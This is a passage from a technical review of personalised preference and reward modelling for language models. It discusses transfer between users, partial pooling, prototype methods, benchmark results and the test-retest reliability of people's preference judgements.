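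On a film-labelling task with users the model had not seen in training, accuracy was 50.0% with the user's own history, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with the history hidden. A random user's history therefore helped almost as much as the user's own. These results come from a single training run with no separately trained baseline, so the benefit of including a history may be overstated.

A third result came from predicting product ratings, which is closer to predicting preferences. The average error was 0.436 stars with the user's own history, 0.446 with a random user's history and 0.447 with no history. Using a random user's history did little harm because the model gained very little from anybody's history.

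A user's history can help simply by giving the model worked examples of the task. *Less Is Personal* (2026) therefore compares each of a user's records with other people's records, matched on properties such as topic, length and relevance to the request. It counts an improvement as personal only to the extent that it exceeds what the matched records provide. With this correction, swapping users' histories comes closer to testing taste, though matched records can still differ in other ways.

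Even a substantial drop in accuracy after swapping histories may not show that the model has learned what someone likes. Romanova and colleagues trained another version in which each user was always paired with the history of the same similar stranger. It reached 78.9% accuracy, almost as good as training on users' own histories. When they gave users their own histories back, accuracy fell to 76.1%. The model may have used the stranger's history to identify the user, or it may have adapted to the kind of content the strangers read, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

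Using a similar person's data can reduce accuracy more than using a very different person's. *PRIME* (2025) replaced both a user's written profile and their adapter with those of people at four levels of similarity. Accuracy fell most with similar users' data and recovered somewhat with very different users' data. *PRIME*'s explanation is that a very different user's data has little bearing on the question, so it has little influence. That fits a system that can disregard irrelevant data, which the news-labelling model evidently did not do.

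Part of a written profile's effect may have nothing to do with the person it describes. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for conversations with assistants, scrambling the profile removed 57% of the shift produced by the true one. *UXBench Pro* attributes the shift to the match between user and profile, but 43% of it remained with the scrambled profile. Using a profile also did not always improve replies. When the conversation already had some history, replies that used the profile were preferred only 41% of the time.

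### Does taste in art fail to transfer?

In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) used five people's ratings of 477 paintings, from 0 to 10, for beauty and for how much they liked them. For the within-rater test, the researchers trained a neural network on one person's ratings of 140 paintings and tested it on that person's ratings of 99 others. For the cross-rater test, they trained it on the average rating of the other four people. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

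| Judgement | Within-rater | Cross-rater | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract art, beauty | 0.404 | 0.359 | +0.045 |
| Abstract art, liking | 0.271 | 0.203 | +0.068 |
| Representational art, beauty | 0.341 | 0.389 | −0.048 |
| Representational art, liking | 0.262 | 0.241 | +0.021 |

The table gives little support to Bethi and colleagues' conclusion, based on the low cross-rater figures, that aesthetic preferences don't generalise well from one person to another. The within-rater correlations average 0.32 and the cross-rater ones 0.30, so a model trained on a person's own ratings did hardly any better than one trained without them, and for the beauty of representational art it did worse.

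If differences in taste were the obstacle, within-rater accuracy should be high and cross-rater accuracy low. When both are low, the cause may be something that affects both tests, such as inconsistent ratings or features that miss what people care about. Bethi and colleagues suggest noisy ratings and too little data as reasons for the weak within-rater results, but they infer the noise from the low accuracy and do not measure it by having people rate the same painting twice.

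A large gap between within-rater and cross-rater correlations can come from a weak model rather than from differences in taste. A simpler model, using eleven hand-made features such as brightness and symmetry, gave correlations for liking abstract art of 0.207 within raters and 0.022 across them. Switching to the neural network raised the cross-rater figure to 0.203 for the same five people and the same paintings, so most of the apparent failure to transfer came from the simpler model.

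The cross-rater model is also a small pooled model, since it learns from the average of four people's ratings. Averaging cancels some of their individual inconsistency, so the model's training data is cleaner than the within-rater model's. The comparison shows that training on 140 of a person's own ratings works about as well as training on 140 averages of four other people's ratings, but it doesn't show how well a model of one rater would predict another.

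Chatbot developers face the same problem when they have few answers from each user. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), a separate preference model for each user performed poorly even on that user when it had little data. Such a model would have a small transfer gap, meaning it would lose little accuracy when applied to someone else, because its accuracy was already low.

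### Testing one person's model on another person's choices

A direct test would fit a preference model to Ana's choices and score it on Ben's. Few studies do this with real people. Eldagla and colleagues did so for chatbot replies and found that the score did not drop. Higashi did so for faces and found that a random stranger's personal code predicted worse than the population average. Both studies swapped only the personal part of the model and kept the parts shared by everyone.

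Studies of personalised image aesthetics, the field that predicts how one person will rate photographs or artworks, mostly do not test one person's model on another person. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) uses 200 people from a photograph dataset and 200 from an art dataset. It fits each person's model to 10 or 100 of their ratings, then tests it on 50 other images rated by the same person. The "cross-database" test in *Scaling Up Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Task Vector Customization* (2024) measures whether a method still works on a new collection of images. *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* (2025) comes closer, with models trained on individual ratings and tested on group averages. They generally predicted the averages about as well as models built for that purpose, but this is little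 evidence of how well one individual's model would suit another.

Work on chatbots has a similar gap. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) tests what it calls generalisation between users, using existing reward models in place of people. In one experiment, the system learns from seven of these models, adapts to an eighth using some of its choices, and then predicts the rest. This measures how quickly the system can learn a new user's preferences, whereas testing one person's model on someone else would require leaving out the adaptation.

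The direct test, if run on ratings, would need to measure accuracy separately for each person. Suppose Ana rates most pictures around 4 out of 5 and Ben rates most around 2. A predictor that gives every picture its rater's average will correlate well with their combined ratings, even though it can't tell a good picture from a bad one. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* notes that adjusting to each rater's average in this way can inflate results on the photograph dataset. Such adjustments would also distort a swap, because Ana's model would predict ratings that are too high for Ben even if it ranked the pictures as he does. Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem.

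The *DesignPref* data would suit a test of one designer's model on another's choices, because all 20 designers judged the same pairs. Peng and colleagues' personal models predicted 60.2% of their own designers' choices, compared with 57.5% for a pooled model trained on 20 times as many labels. The difference is about three of the 120 test pairs per designer. Across the full set of pairs, two randomly chosen designers agreed 62.4% of the time, so another designer's answers were a slightly better guide to a designer's choices than that designer's own model.

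These figures don't show how large the transfer gap is. If a personal model has learned only what designers have in common, it should also score about 60% on a colleague's choices, and the gap would be close to zero. If its mistakes about its own designer are unrelated to how the colleague differs from that designer, it should score about 53%, a gap of about 7 points. Scoring each designer's model on the other 19 designers' choices would show which estimate is closer.

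## What do personal models inherit from population models?

Even with hundreds of judgements from each designer, the personal models in *DesignPref* barely beat the pooled one. Most people supply far fewer judgements. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on PRISM users who averaged 14.5 comparisons each. Separate small networks for each person reached 52.8% accuracy, hardly better than guessing, while a pooled model reached 77.9%.

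Developers therefore fit most of a personal model to other people's judgements and only a small part to the person's own answers. This makes personalisation possible with ten or twenty comparisons, but it builds in the assumptions that a typical person is a good first guess about a new one, that one set of features covers everybody's tastes, that new users resemble earlier ones, that everyone answers equally consistently, and that preferences stay fixed.

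### A typical person as the first guess

In its simplest form, partial pooling is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (mean of the person's own ratings) + (1 − w) × (population mean), where w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of ratings from the person, σ² is the variance of the noise in a single rating, and τ² is the variance of true preferences between people. The person's own ratings get more weight when there are many of them, when they have little noise, or when people's preferences differ a lot.

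Suppose the ratings record how strongly someone prefers detailed replies to short ones. The population mean is +1, but Dora's true value is −1, so she prefers short replies. With a between-person variance of 0.25 and a noise variance of 4, the ratio σ²/τ² is 16. After four ratings, w is 4/20 = 0.2, and the expected estimate is:

0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (+1) = +0.6

This estimate has the wrong sign, so the assistant will give Dora the detailed replies she dislikes. The expected estimate reaches zero only after 16 ratings, and after 48 it is −0.5, half her true value. The estimate would be negative after four ratings only if those ratings averaged below −4, which has a probability of about 0.1%.

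The formula still does well on average. After four ratings, its mean squared error across the population is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for using the population mean for everyone and 1.00 for using only each person's own ratings. For Dora, the error is 2.60 with partial pooling and 1.00 with her own ratings alone. A developer who checks only the average error will choose partial pooling and won't notice that it makes the predictions for Dora worse.

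The number of people like Dora depends on the shape of the distribution of preferences, which the formula ignores. Dora is four standard deviations below the mean. If preferences follow a bell curve, only about 3 people in 100,000 are that far below it. But a population with one person in 17 at −1 and everyone else at +1.125 has the same mean and variance. A developer who modelled these two groups separately would need about five of Dora's ratings, on average, before the model gave her a higher probability of belonging to the smaller group than to the larger one.

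*One Adapts to Any* trains a shared starting point for personal models instead of using the population mean. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, represents each person's preferences as a weighted mix of two shared base functions. During training, it splits each user's comparisons into a small set and a large one. An inner step adjusts the shared starting weights to fit the small set. An outer step changes the starting weights and the base functions so that the adjusted weights better predict the large set. Over many users, this produces a starting point from which a small adjustment helps most people. The outer step also gives more influence to users whose choices the model predicts badly.

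When *One Adapts to Any* fitted each user's weights without the starting point, accuracy on PRISM fell from 64.8% to 63.1%, below a pooled model's 64.3%.

But a small adjustment may not change the weights enough for someone like Dora. In the PRISM set-up, each person gets one step at a learning rate of 0.001. *One Adapts to Any* uses the Adam optimiser, whose first step changes each weight by about the learning rate. Everyone's weights therefore stay close to the starting point, and unless the base functions produce very large scores, the gain may come largely from better shared functions. Scoring users with one another's weights, as Eldagla and colleagues did, would test this.

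### A shared set of features

*One Adapts to Any*, the reward-feature model and the method of Eldagla and colleagues all rely on shared features. They can therefore fail someone whose taste depends on a property that few training users cared about, such as a person who dislikes tables because her screen reader handles them badly.

Features from a pooled model are particularly likely to leave out properties that people disagree about. When opposite tastes cancel out, as Ana's and Ben's did over formality, training does little to make the model represent that property. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* tested this with synthetic users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a reply, such as its length or its number of adverbs, giving 8,192 possible users. The reward-feature model learned its features from comparisons labelled with the rater's identity.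 These features were then frozen, and weights were fitted for 500 new users.

With ten comparisons per new user, the first model predicted about 70% of their choices. A second model kept the features of an ordinary pooled model and refitted only the final layer for each user. It did no better than the pooled model without personalisation. Other methods built on existing reward models, including most of those that *One Adapts to Any* compares, may have the same problem, because they reuse features learned in training that ignored who made each choice.

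The number of raters also limits what the features can cover. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* derives a bound on the difference between a model's average loss on the training data and its average loss across the whole population. With m raters who each judge n comparisons, the leading part of the bound is:

√(2g × (W/n + B) / m)

W is the average variance of the loss within a rater's comparisons, B is the variance between raters' average losses, and g depends on how certain the bound needs to be. Collecting more comparisons per rater reduces W/n, but only adding more raters reduces the part that comes from B.

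With W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and a budget of 1,000 comparisons, the leading part of the bound is about 4.6 times as large when ten raters judge 100 comparisons each as when 1,000 raters judge one each. Unlimited further answers from the same ten raters would lower the ten-rater value by only 2%. The bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a different rater, but a developer needs several answers from each rater to learn features that separate people, because a single comparison reveals almost nothing about a rater's weights.

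The bound also shows a disadvantage of personalisation. If everyone has the same preferences, letting the model distinguish between users can't improve the best achievable prediction and generally increases the data needed to reach it.

There is some evidence that people share features in the required sense. Sui and colleagues trained adapters for one group of users and looked for directions of change that these adapters had in common. They found 32 directions, 0.8% of those available, that accounted for 54% to 68% of the squared magnitude of the changes in other users' adapters, compared with 0.78% for random directions. Some of the remaining 32% to 46% may be noise from training on one person's data.

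Sui and colleagues then measured which of eight shared directions helped on film-labelling and news-labelling tasks. The rankings of the directions agreed more between requests from the same user (correlations of 0.145 for films and 0.400 for news) than between users (0.008 and 0.059). However, differences between one user's requests accounted for 83% of the variation for films and 61% for news. One fixed set of weights per person therefore misses much of the variation, at least on these tasks, which involve labelling rather than preference.

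### Prototypes and similar users

Instead of letting each person's weights vary freely, a developer can describe people as blends of a few typical users. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, call these typical users prototypes. In one version of their method, each prototype is an ideal point in a learned space, and a person prefers the reply that lies closer to her own ideal point. That point is a weighted average of the prototypes:

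a = w₁p₁ + … + w_Kp_K, with every w at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1

The developer first fits the space and the prototypes to everyone's choices. For a new user, the developer keeps these fixed and fits only the K weights. With two prototypes, a single number determines both weights, so a few comparisons can narrow it down considerably.

The restriction on the weights also limits which preferences the model can represent. Suppose the prototypes' ideal levels of detail range from 0.2 to 0.9, while Dora's is −0.5. Every weighted average lies between 0.2 and 0.9, so the model can never represent her preference, however many comparisons she provides. Partial pooling would eventually reach it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method won't generalise to new users outside the range spanned by the prototypes, and suggest adding prototypes as new users arrive.

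*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies prototypes to a language model that writes out its reasons before scoring a reply. The model reads a person's earlier choices, describes their preferences for the current situation, turns that description into weighted criteria, and scores each reply against them. Zhang and colleagues convert these descriptions into lists of numbers, group similar ones, and use each group's centre as an initial prototype. They then adjust the prototypes to better predict their members' choices.

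The system generates several sets of criteria from the person's history, scores the reply against each, and averages the scores. It then finds the most similar users within the nearest prototype, scores the reply using their preferences, and averages those scores. It adds the two averages, so the person and her neighbours have equal weight. If Dora's criteria favour the short reply by 1 point and her neighbours' favour the detailed one by 1.5, the detailed reply scores higher. In partial pooling, her influence would grow as she gave more ratings, but this sum gives her the same weight after 500 choices as after five.

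Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.31% over earlier methods on personalised benchmarks, plus about 3% from extra scoring. The extra scoring includes repeated scores from the person's own history, and averaging these reduces noise whether or not similar users help, so the 3% doesn't measure what similar users contribute.

In another experiment, *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave a new simulated user the preference model of the existing user with the most similar preferences, unchanged. This model was only marginally better than the pooled model, but the dataset had just eight simulated users, so the nearest match may not have been very near.

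### New users who resemble earlier ones

Shared features and prototypes are useful for a new person only if the training users included people like her. Chen and colleagues make this explicit in their theory, which assumes that training users and new users come from the same population. For a simplified version of their model, the extra error on new users is at most on the order of:

√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m)

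Here N is the number of training users, m the number of comparisons from each user, D the number of dimensions in the space, and K the number of prototypes. The first term shrinks as more people contribute to training, and the second shrinks as each person gives more comparisons. Neither term covers a new user from a different population, such as a hospital patient using a model trained on students.

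Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, built a system that learns its assumptions about people from each user in turn. In their tutoring test, each student asks 24 questions. For each question, the system shows answers in two of six styles, which include rigorous proofs, worked examples and guiding questions, and records which answer the student prefers. After the session, it uses these choices to update a mixture of several typical preference patterns. It starts from that mixture for the next student, then shifts the balance between the patterns as she makes her own choices.

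The system, CODuel, was tested on students and topics not used in its design. It removed between 44% and 48% of the avoidable loss from showing two styles at random, a little over half of what the best fixed weights for each student could have removed in hindsight. Language models simulated all the students. Two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons from the described students' point of view. The simulated choices matched one researcher's 74% of the time and the other's 73%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time. This is evidence that the models interpreted the written profiles much as the researchers did, but it doesn't show that real students would choose the same way.

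Puech and colleagues also designed a test in which borrowing from earlier students can't help. They shuffled the labels of the six teaching styles separately for each simulated student and kept each shuffle fixed throughout the session. The system can still learn what the current student likes, but nothing it learned from earlier students about a label such as "worked examples" applies to her. If it does worse than a system that starts afresh with every student, the difference is the harm done by borrowing.

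This test doesn't quite reproduce Dora's problem. When no two students share a pattern, the learned mixture should become a vague starting point that is easy to override. When most people are alike and a few are not, the mixture can become confident about the majority and slow to adjust to the exceptions.

Some of what a system learns from other people is how to use a person's history, which doesn't depend on those people's tastes. *HyperHarness* (2026) trains a generator that reads a user's history and produces a personalised harness, the instructions and procedures that govern how a language model uses that history. To test whether the training transfers to different users, the paper grouped users by their histories and tested on groups that were not used in training. Training still improved results for the new groups on two datasets, where the method beat every alternative by up to 5.99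 and 4.22 points. The paper attributes this to procedures such as separating lasting preferences from incidental behaviour and writing more targeted searches.

On a third dataset, MemoryCD, the method did worse than giving the language model a long stretch of the user's history, and with the smaller of the two models it did worse after training than before. So procedures don't always transfer either. *HyperHarness* suggests they transfer when the same rules for selecting evidence work across groups.

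### Equally consistent answers

The partial-pooling formula uses the same noise variance, here 4, for everybody. Suppose Dora is unusually consistent and her noise variance is only 1. After four ratings, her own answers should get a weight of 0.5, but the formula gives them 0.2. A careless rater with a noise variance of 16 should get 0.06 and also gets 0.2. As a result, a consistent person with unusual tastes has too little influence over her own model, and a careless person's random answers are treated as taste.

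CODuel formally makes the same assumption, with a single noise setting for all users and questions. In a Bradley-Terry model, however, doubling a person's weights has the same effect on her choices as halving the noise, so a method that lets the overall size of the weights vary can still represent both decisive and erratic users. Prototype methods restrict that size. Chen and colleagues let the relationship between scores and choices differ from user to user, but still require the weights to add up to 1.

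Meta Reward Modeling gives more weight in training to users whose preferences it predicts poorly, whom *One Adapts to Any* describes as having unique or inconsistent feedback. This helps the model learn unique tastes, but it also makes the model fit noise from people who answer inconsistently. In the paper's experiments, accuracy fell when nearly all the weight went to the worst-predicted users, as one would expect if many of them were simply unpredictable.

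Synthetic tests rarely expose this problem. The simulated users in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* always choose the reply with the higher score, as do those in two of Dong and colleagues' three datasets. Real users who contradict themselves would need more comparisons than these experiments suggest.

### Preferences that stay fixed

In most of these methods, the order of a person's choices makes no difference. The partial-pooling formula gives all her ratings equal weight, and Zhang and colleagues limit the history they give their model by selecting past choices at random. Puech and colleagues assume fixed preferences only within a session, a much weaker assumption, but their users never return for a second session.

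A model that assumes fixed preferences serves people poorly when their preferences change, especially those with the longest rating histories. Suppose someone gives 40 ratings while her true value is +1, and then her true value changes to −1. With the same variances as before, the expected estimate reaches zero only after 56 new ratings, compared with 16 for Dora, who had no earlier ratings. Over weeks and months, the assumption of fixed preferences is doubtful for many people.

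### Can a population describe one person?

Psychologists have debated a more general version of this question. In *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science* (2004), Molenaar argued that results about differences between people apply to changes within one person only if everyone follows the same statistical process and that process does not change over time. Such a process is called ergodic, and Molenaar thought few psychological processes would qualify.

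In *Lack of Group-to-Individual Generalizability Is a Threat to Human Subjects Research* (2018), Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus used six sets of repeated measurements to compare variation across people with variation within individuals over time. The averages agreed reasonably well, but the variance was two to four times larger within individuals than across the group.

A preference model can go wrong by learning patterns that hold across users but not within a single user. Suppose people who like detailed replies also tend to like formal ones. A system may learn a single feature that combines detail with formality, which works for most users. If Ana wants detail in a casual tone, no weight on that feature will match her preferences.

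In *Ergodicity Is Sufficient but Not Necessary for Group-to-Individual Generalizability* (2019), a reply to Fisher and colleagues, Adolf and Fried argue that a particular group result may hold for individuals even when the strict conditions for ergodicity fail. Group and individual averages can match even when the variances differ, so researchers have to check the specific quantity they care about.

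Partial pooling also partly answers Molenaar's objection, because it estimates how much people differ instead of assuming that they are identical. It still needs a correct description of how they differ, as the one-in-17 population shows. In some areas, such as Higashi's face ratings, features learned from other people do describe most individuals fairly well. The objection is therefore a good reason to test borrowed features on individuals before relying on them, but not to stop borrowing. A model fitted to 15 comparisons from one person also has serious errors.

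### Results for seen and unseen users

Seen users' choices are used to train the shared parts. Unseen users provide some comparisons, but only to fit their own personal parts. *One Adapts to Any* randomly divided users into these two groups 20 times. It used PRISM and a dataset of 40 people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The Reddit dataset was limited to 100 training pairs per seen user and 50 per unseen user.

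| Method | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | Reddit, seen | Reddit, unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled model | 64.3% | 64.2% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.8% | 64.9% | 68.7% | 69.0% |
| VPL (reads past choices as a hidden code) | 64.6% | 64.0% | 67.6% | 67.7% |
| LoRe (weights on shared base functions) | 63.0% | 63.1% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| PAL (prototypes) | 61.7% | 61.4% | 65.8% | 65.9% |

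The table shows Meta Reward Modeling with the same underlying reward model that most of the other methods use. *One Adapts to Any* also reports 65.2% to 69.6% with a newer reward model, but part of that advantage may come from starting with a better model.

Seen and unseen users get nearly identical results, probably because the methods learn little that is specific to anyone. It is less likely that the methods adapt very well to new people, since the pooled model, which doesn't adapt at all, shows the same pattern and is within about a point of the best method. *One Adapts to Any* likewise concludes that existing approaches struggle to extract strong individual signals from so little data.

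Chen and colleagues report a different result for the prototype method, also on Reddit summaries. Their version of the data replaces the annotators' choices with a rule that most users prefer the longer summary and the rest prefer the shorter one. The prototype method scored 92.8% for seen users and 91.6% for unseen users who gave ten comparisons each. A rival method, which learns a separate representation for each training user but treats all new users alike, scored 91.0% for seen users and 55.3% for unseen users. Two prototypes suit this data because the rule creates exactly two types of user. On the annotators' real choices, the prototype method did worse than a pooled model.

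Averages can also hide people whom a method serves badly. For the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users, Meta Reward Modeling was right only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Chance alone could produce a similar result. If the method's true accuracy were 65% for every user and each had ten test comparisons, the bottom tenth would score about 37%. The 38% figure is weak evidence that the method consistently predicts the opposite of what particular people prefer. Testing the same users on a second set of comparisons would show whether the method still predicted their choices badly.

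### When one model per person is enough

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. Training a separate preference model for each person came second, at most 6% behind a method that combines user-specific training with training shared by everyone. Their datasets had five to eight users and 53,000 to 333,000 samples. Rezk and colleagues used a very different amount of data, which may explain why their result of 52.8% for separate networks seems to contradict this finding. For a new user with 30 to 300 comparisons, Dong and colleagues found that a method trained to adapt from a few examples came close to individual models trained on the full data.

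Separate models also captured minority preferences better. One simulated user in the PersonalLLM data agreed with the majority on only 33% of comparisons. The pooled model failed to capture this user's preferences, while the user's own model succeeded. The method with shared training succeeded only partly, even though it had the highest average accuracy.

Personalisation helped little where people mostly agreed. The five Reddit annotators each matched the majority on between 81% and 87% of comparisons, and most methods performed about equally well for them. The gains were largest on one of the synthetic datasets, which was designed to contain opposite preferences. Dong and colleagues describe the room for improvement as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the noise ceiling. They couldn't measure that ceiling for the real annotators because the data contain no repeated judgements.

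Individual models also lost some of what the shared model had learned. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a general preference model to individual users, its accuracy on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20% with the two synthetic datasets. It stayed about the same with the Reddit data, where there was little individual taste to learn. Fine-tuning a model to a user who likes confident, direct replies could therefore make it worse at recognising unsafe or incorrect ones.

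*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow an individual's requirements. Each item has a question, a user profile and two replies, one written to satisfy that user's criteria and the other to violate them. None of the general reward models tested scored above 76%. These scores aren't directly comparable with accuracy on PRISM, because a written rubric is a clearer target than a person who sometimes contradicts herself. The benchmark also tests only whether a model can apply stated criteria, not whether it can infer them from a few choices.

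### Accurate scores and better replies

*Personalized RewardBench* also compares each model's ranking on the benchmark with its usefulness for producing replies. Rezk and colleagues found that the two do not always match. They used each preference model to guide a language model as it wrote. At every step, the system adds the preference model's score for each possible next word to the language model's own score, then picks the word with the highest total. They checked whether this combined score still ranked the user's preferred reply above the rejected one.

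The table shows their results for Reddit summaries with the largest language model they tried on this dataset (1.7 billion parameters). Users in this dataset had simple either-or preferences about style.

| Method | Preference model alone | Combined with the language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate network per user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Pooled model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
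| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| No preference model | – | 64.6% |

Every preference model in the table except LoRe made the combined score worse than the language model's score alone. Across the methods, the two accuracies had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of only 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. One likely reason is that this way of writing requires scores for unfinished replies, whereas preference models usually learn from complete ones.

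On PRISM, the correlation was similarly weak, and every personal method was less accurate than the main pooled model. The best personal method reached 74.3%, compared with 77.9% for the pooled model. But a second pooled model, which averaged scores over all the words in a reply, reached only 62.1%. The gap between the two pooled models suggests that technical choices matter at least as much here as personalisation does.

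Rezk and colleagues then had the system generate titles from the abstracts of researchers' papers and compared them with the actual titles. Methods that differed by 20 points in ranking accuracy produced titles of almost the same quality. With language models of at least 3 billion parameters, showing the language model relevant examples of the person's past preferences worked better than using a preference model. At 7 billion parameters, this scored about 3 ROUGE-1 points higher than the best preference model.

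The weak link between ranking accuracy and reply quality may be specific to using a preference model to guide each word. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, language models first wrote up to 40 complete replies, and the preference model then chose one. As the number of replies grew, the 500 synthetic users more often preferred the reward-feature model's choice to the pooled model's. Rezk and colleagues reject this approach for everyday use because generating so many replies takes too long. Where the delay is acceptable, better ranking of complete replies can give people replies they prefer.

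## How often do people contradict their own earlier judgements?

Suppose Ana answers 100 comparisons today and the same 100 a year later, and 15 of her answers differ. Her preferences may have changed, but 15 answers might also have differed if she had repeated the questions tomorrow. To measure this inconsistency, researchers run a test-retest study, in which the same people answer the same questions again after a gap too short for their preferences to change much. The disagreement between the two sets of answers is called response instability. Researchers need to measure it before claiming preference drift, because only disagreement beyond it can count as change.

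### The same kidney patients, up to twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. In the larger of two experiments, with 52 people in the analysis, each of the six appeared twice per session. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to notice.

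Stability here is the share of repeats on which a person made their own more common choice. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, but with 20 repeats, a person choosing by coin toss would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

Stability was at least 99% on pairs where nearly everyone agreed on the patient. Boerstler and colleagues report instability of around 10–18% on controversial pairs across their two experiments, but the individual pairs that split opinion enough to meet their definition of controversial range only from 10% to 14%. Just 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

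Stability differs from the agreement between two sittings that most retest studies report. If everyone answered each question 20 times, the reported averages and spreads are enough to estimate that agreement. The last two columns below give these estimates.

| Controversial pair | Stability | Same person, two answers agree | Two different people agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More life gained and more dependents, or longer wait and more work hours | 85.8% | 79% | 53% |
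| Longer wait and one dependent, or more life gained and more work hours | 86.4% | 80% | 50% |
| Longer wait and lower weight, or more life gained and more dependents | 87.9% | 82% | 60% |

People contradicted their earlier judgements on about a fifth of repeats, but they still agreed with themselves far more often than with each other. A personal model therefore has some stable, individual preferences to learn.

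Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of the instability. Participants saw a confirmation window after each choice, and they went back to change their answer in under 2% of trials. They also took 1 to 5 seconds longer, on average, over answers that went against their usual choice. Answers were less stable when the decision was close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and used it to score the patients. On the controversial pairs, the further apart the two patients' scores were for a given person, the more stable that person's answers were (a rank correlation of 0.54).

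Fitting a personal model is awkward because people reveal most about how they trade one feature against another when choosing between options they like almost equally, which is also when a single answer is least reliable.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared what the models predicted for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. They find the small difference surprising, but it understates how distinctive people are. The models used to compare different people each learned from all of one person's sessions, while those used to compare a person's own sessions each learned from only one and were therefore noisier.

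Even for a simulated participant who always followed the same rule, session models agreed only 88.6% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly. For real participants, agreement fell to 79.6%. Errors could cause such a drop, since the simulated participant made none, and a person with fixed priorities who sometimes made them would produce session models that disagree more often. The drop therefore doesn't show that people change how they decide from one session to the next, although Boerstler and colleagues take it as evidence that they do.

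### Should one person die to save five?

A larger retest study found much the same inconsistency. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which an agent could cause one person's death to save five others. Participants rated whether the agent should do it from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not"). They rated the same dilemmas again 6 to 8 days later, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

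About half of the ratings (49%) changed. Most changed only in degree, but 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, shifting by 3.6 points on average. More than half of participants (54%) reversed at least one of their six judgements, so the reversals did not come from only a few people. The rate also varied by dilemma, with 8% of ratings crossing the midpoint in one about a transplant and 20% in one about gas.

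The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66, which is not unusual for moral questions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list earlier retest correlations between 0.44 and 0.82. Correlations for ratings of taste are similar, at 0.59 to 0.71 for the artworks in the studies by Leder and colleagues and by Higashi.

### The best accuracy any model could reach

To work out the noise ceiling, suppose Ana has one preferred answer to each question and gives the other answer with probability ε, independently each time. Two of her answers agree if both match her preference or both go against it:

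A = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε)

The best possible model always predicts her preferred answer and is right whenever she gives it, so the ceiling is 1 − ε. Solving the equation for ε gives the ceiling in terms of agreement:

ceiling = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If Ana agrees with herself 85% of the time, then 2A − 1 is 0.70, its square root is 0.837, and the ceiling is 91.8%, so her error rate is about 8%. The ceiling is higher than her self-agreement because an error in either of her two answers can make them disagree, while the ideal model's prediction never contains an error.

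This calculation assumes that every question is equally hard, but the kidney study shows that this can be far from true. Some questions have an obvious answer, and people answer others almost at random. The three cases below all have the same overall agreement.

| Ana's questions | Agreement | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All have an 8% error rate | 85% | 92% |
| Half have no errors, half have an 18% error rate | 85% | 91% |
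| 70% have no errors, 30% are coin tosses | 85% | 85% |

In the last case, Ana's answers agree on all of the 70% and on half of the 30%, which gives 85%. The best model is also right on all of the 70% and half of the 30%. This is the worst case, because the true ceiling can never fall below the agreement, A. The square root in the formula bends downwards, so applying the formula to the average agreement gives at least as high a number as applying it to each question and then averaging. The true ceiling therefore lies between A and the formula's value, here between 85% and 92%.

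The kidney data can be used to check the formula, because a model that always predicted a person's usual choice would be right exactly as often as the person made that choice, which is their stability. For the second controversial pair, the formula gives a ceiling of 88% from the 80% agreement, while the stability figure gives 86.4%. The two differ because some people found the question harder than others did, even though everyone saw the same one. The true ceiling is probably slightly below 86.4%, since luck inflates the stability figure.

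In the earlier invented example, Ana's model predicted 76% of her choices. If she agreed with herself on only 70% of repeats, the ceiling would lie between 70% and 82%, and the model could already be close to the best possible. The same reasoning applies to Prolific's chatbot comparisons, where predictions stalled at about 66%. If that is the ceiling, people should agree with themselves on only 55% to 66% of repeated comparisons. Much higher agreement would mean that the predictions could be improved.

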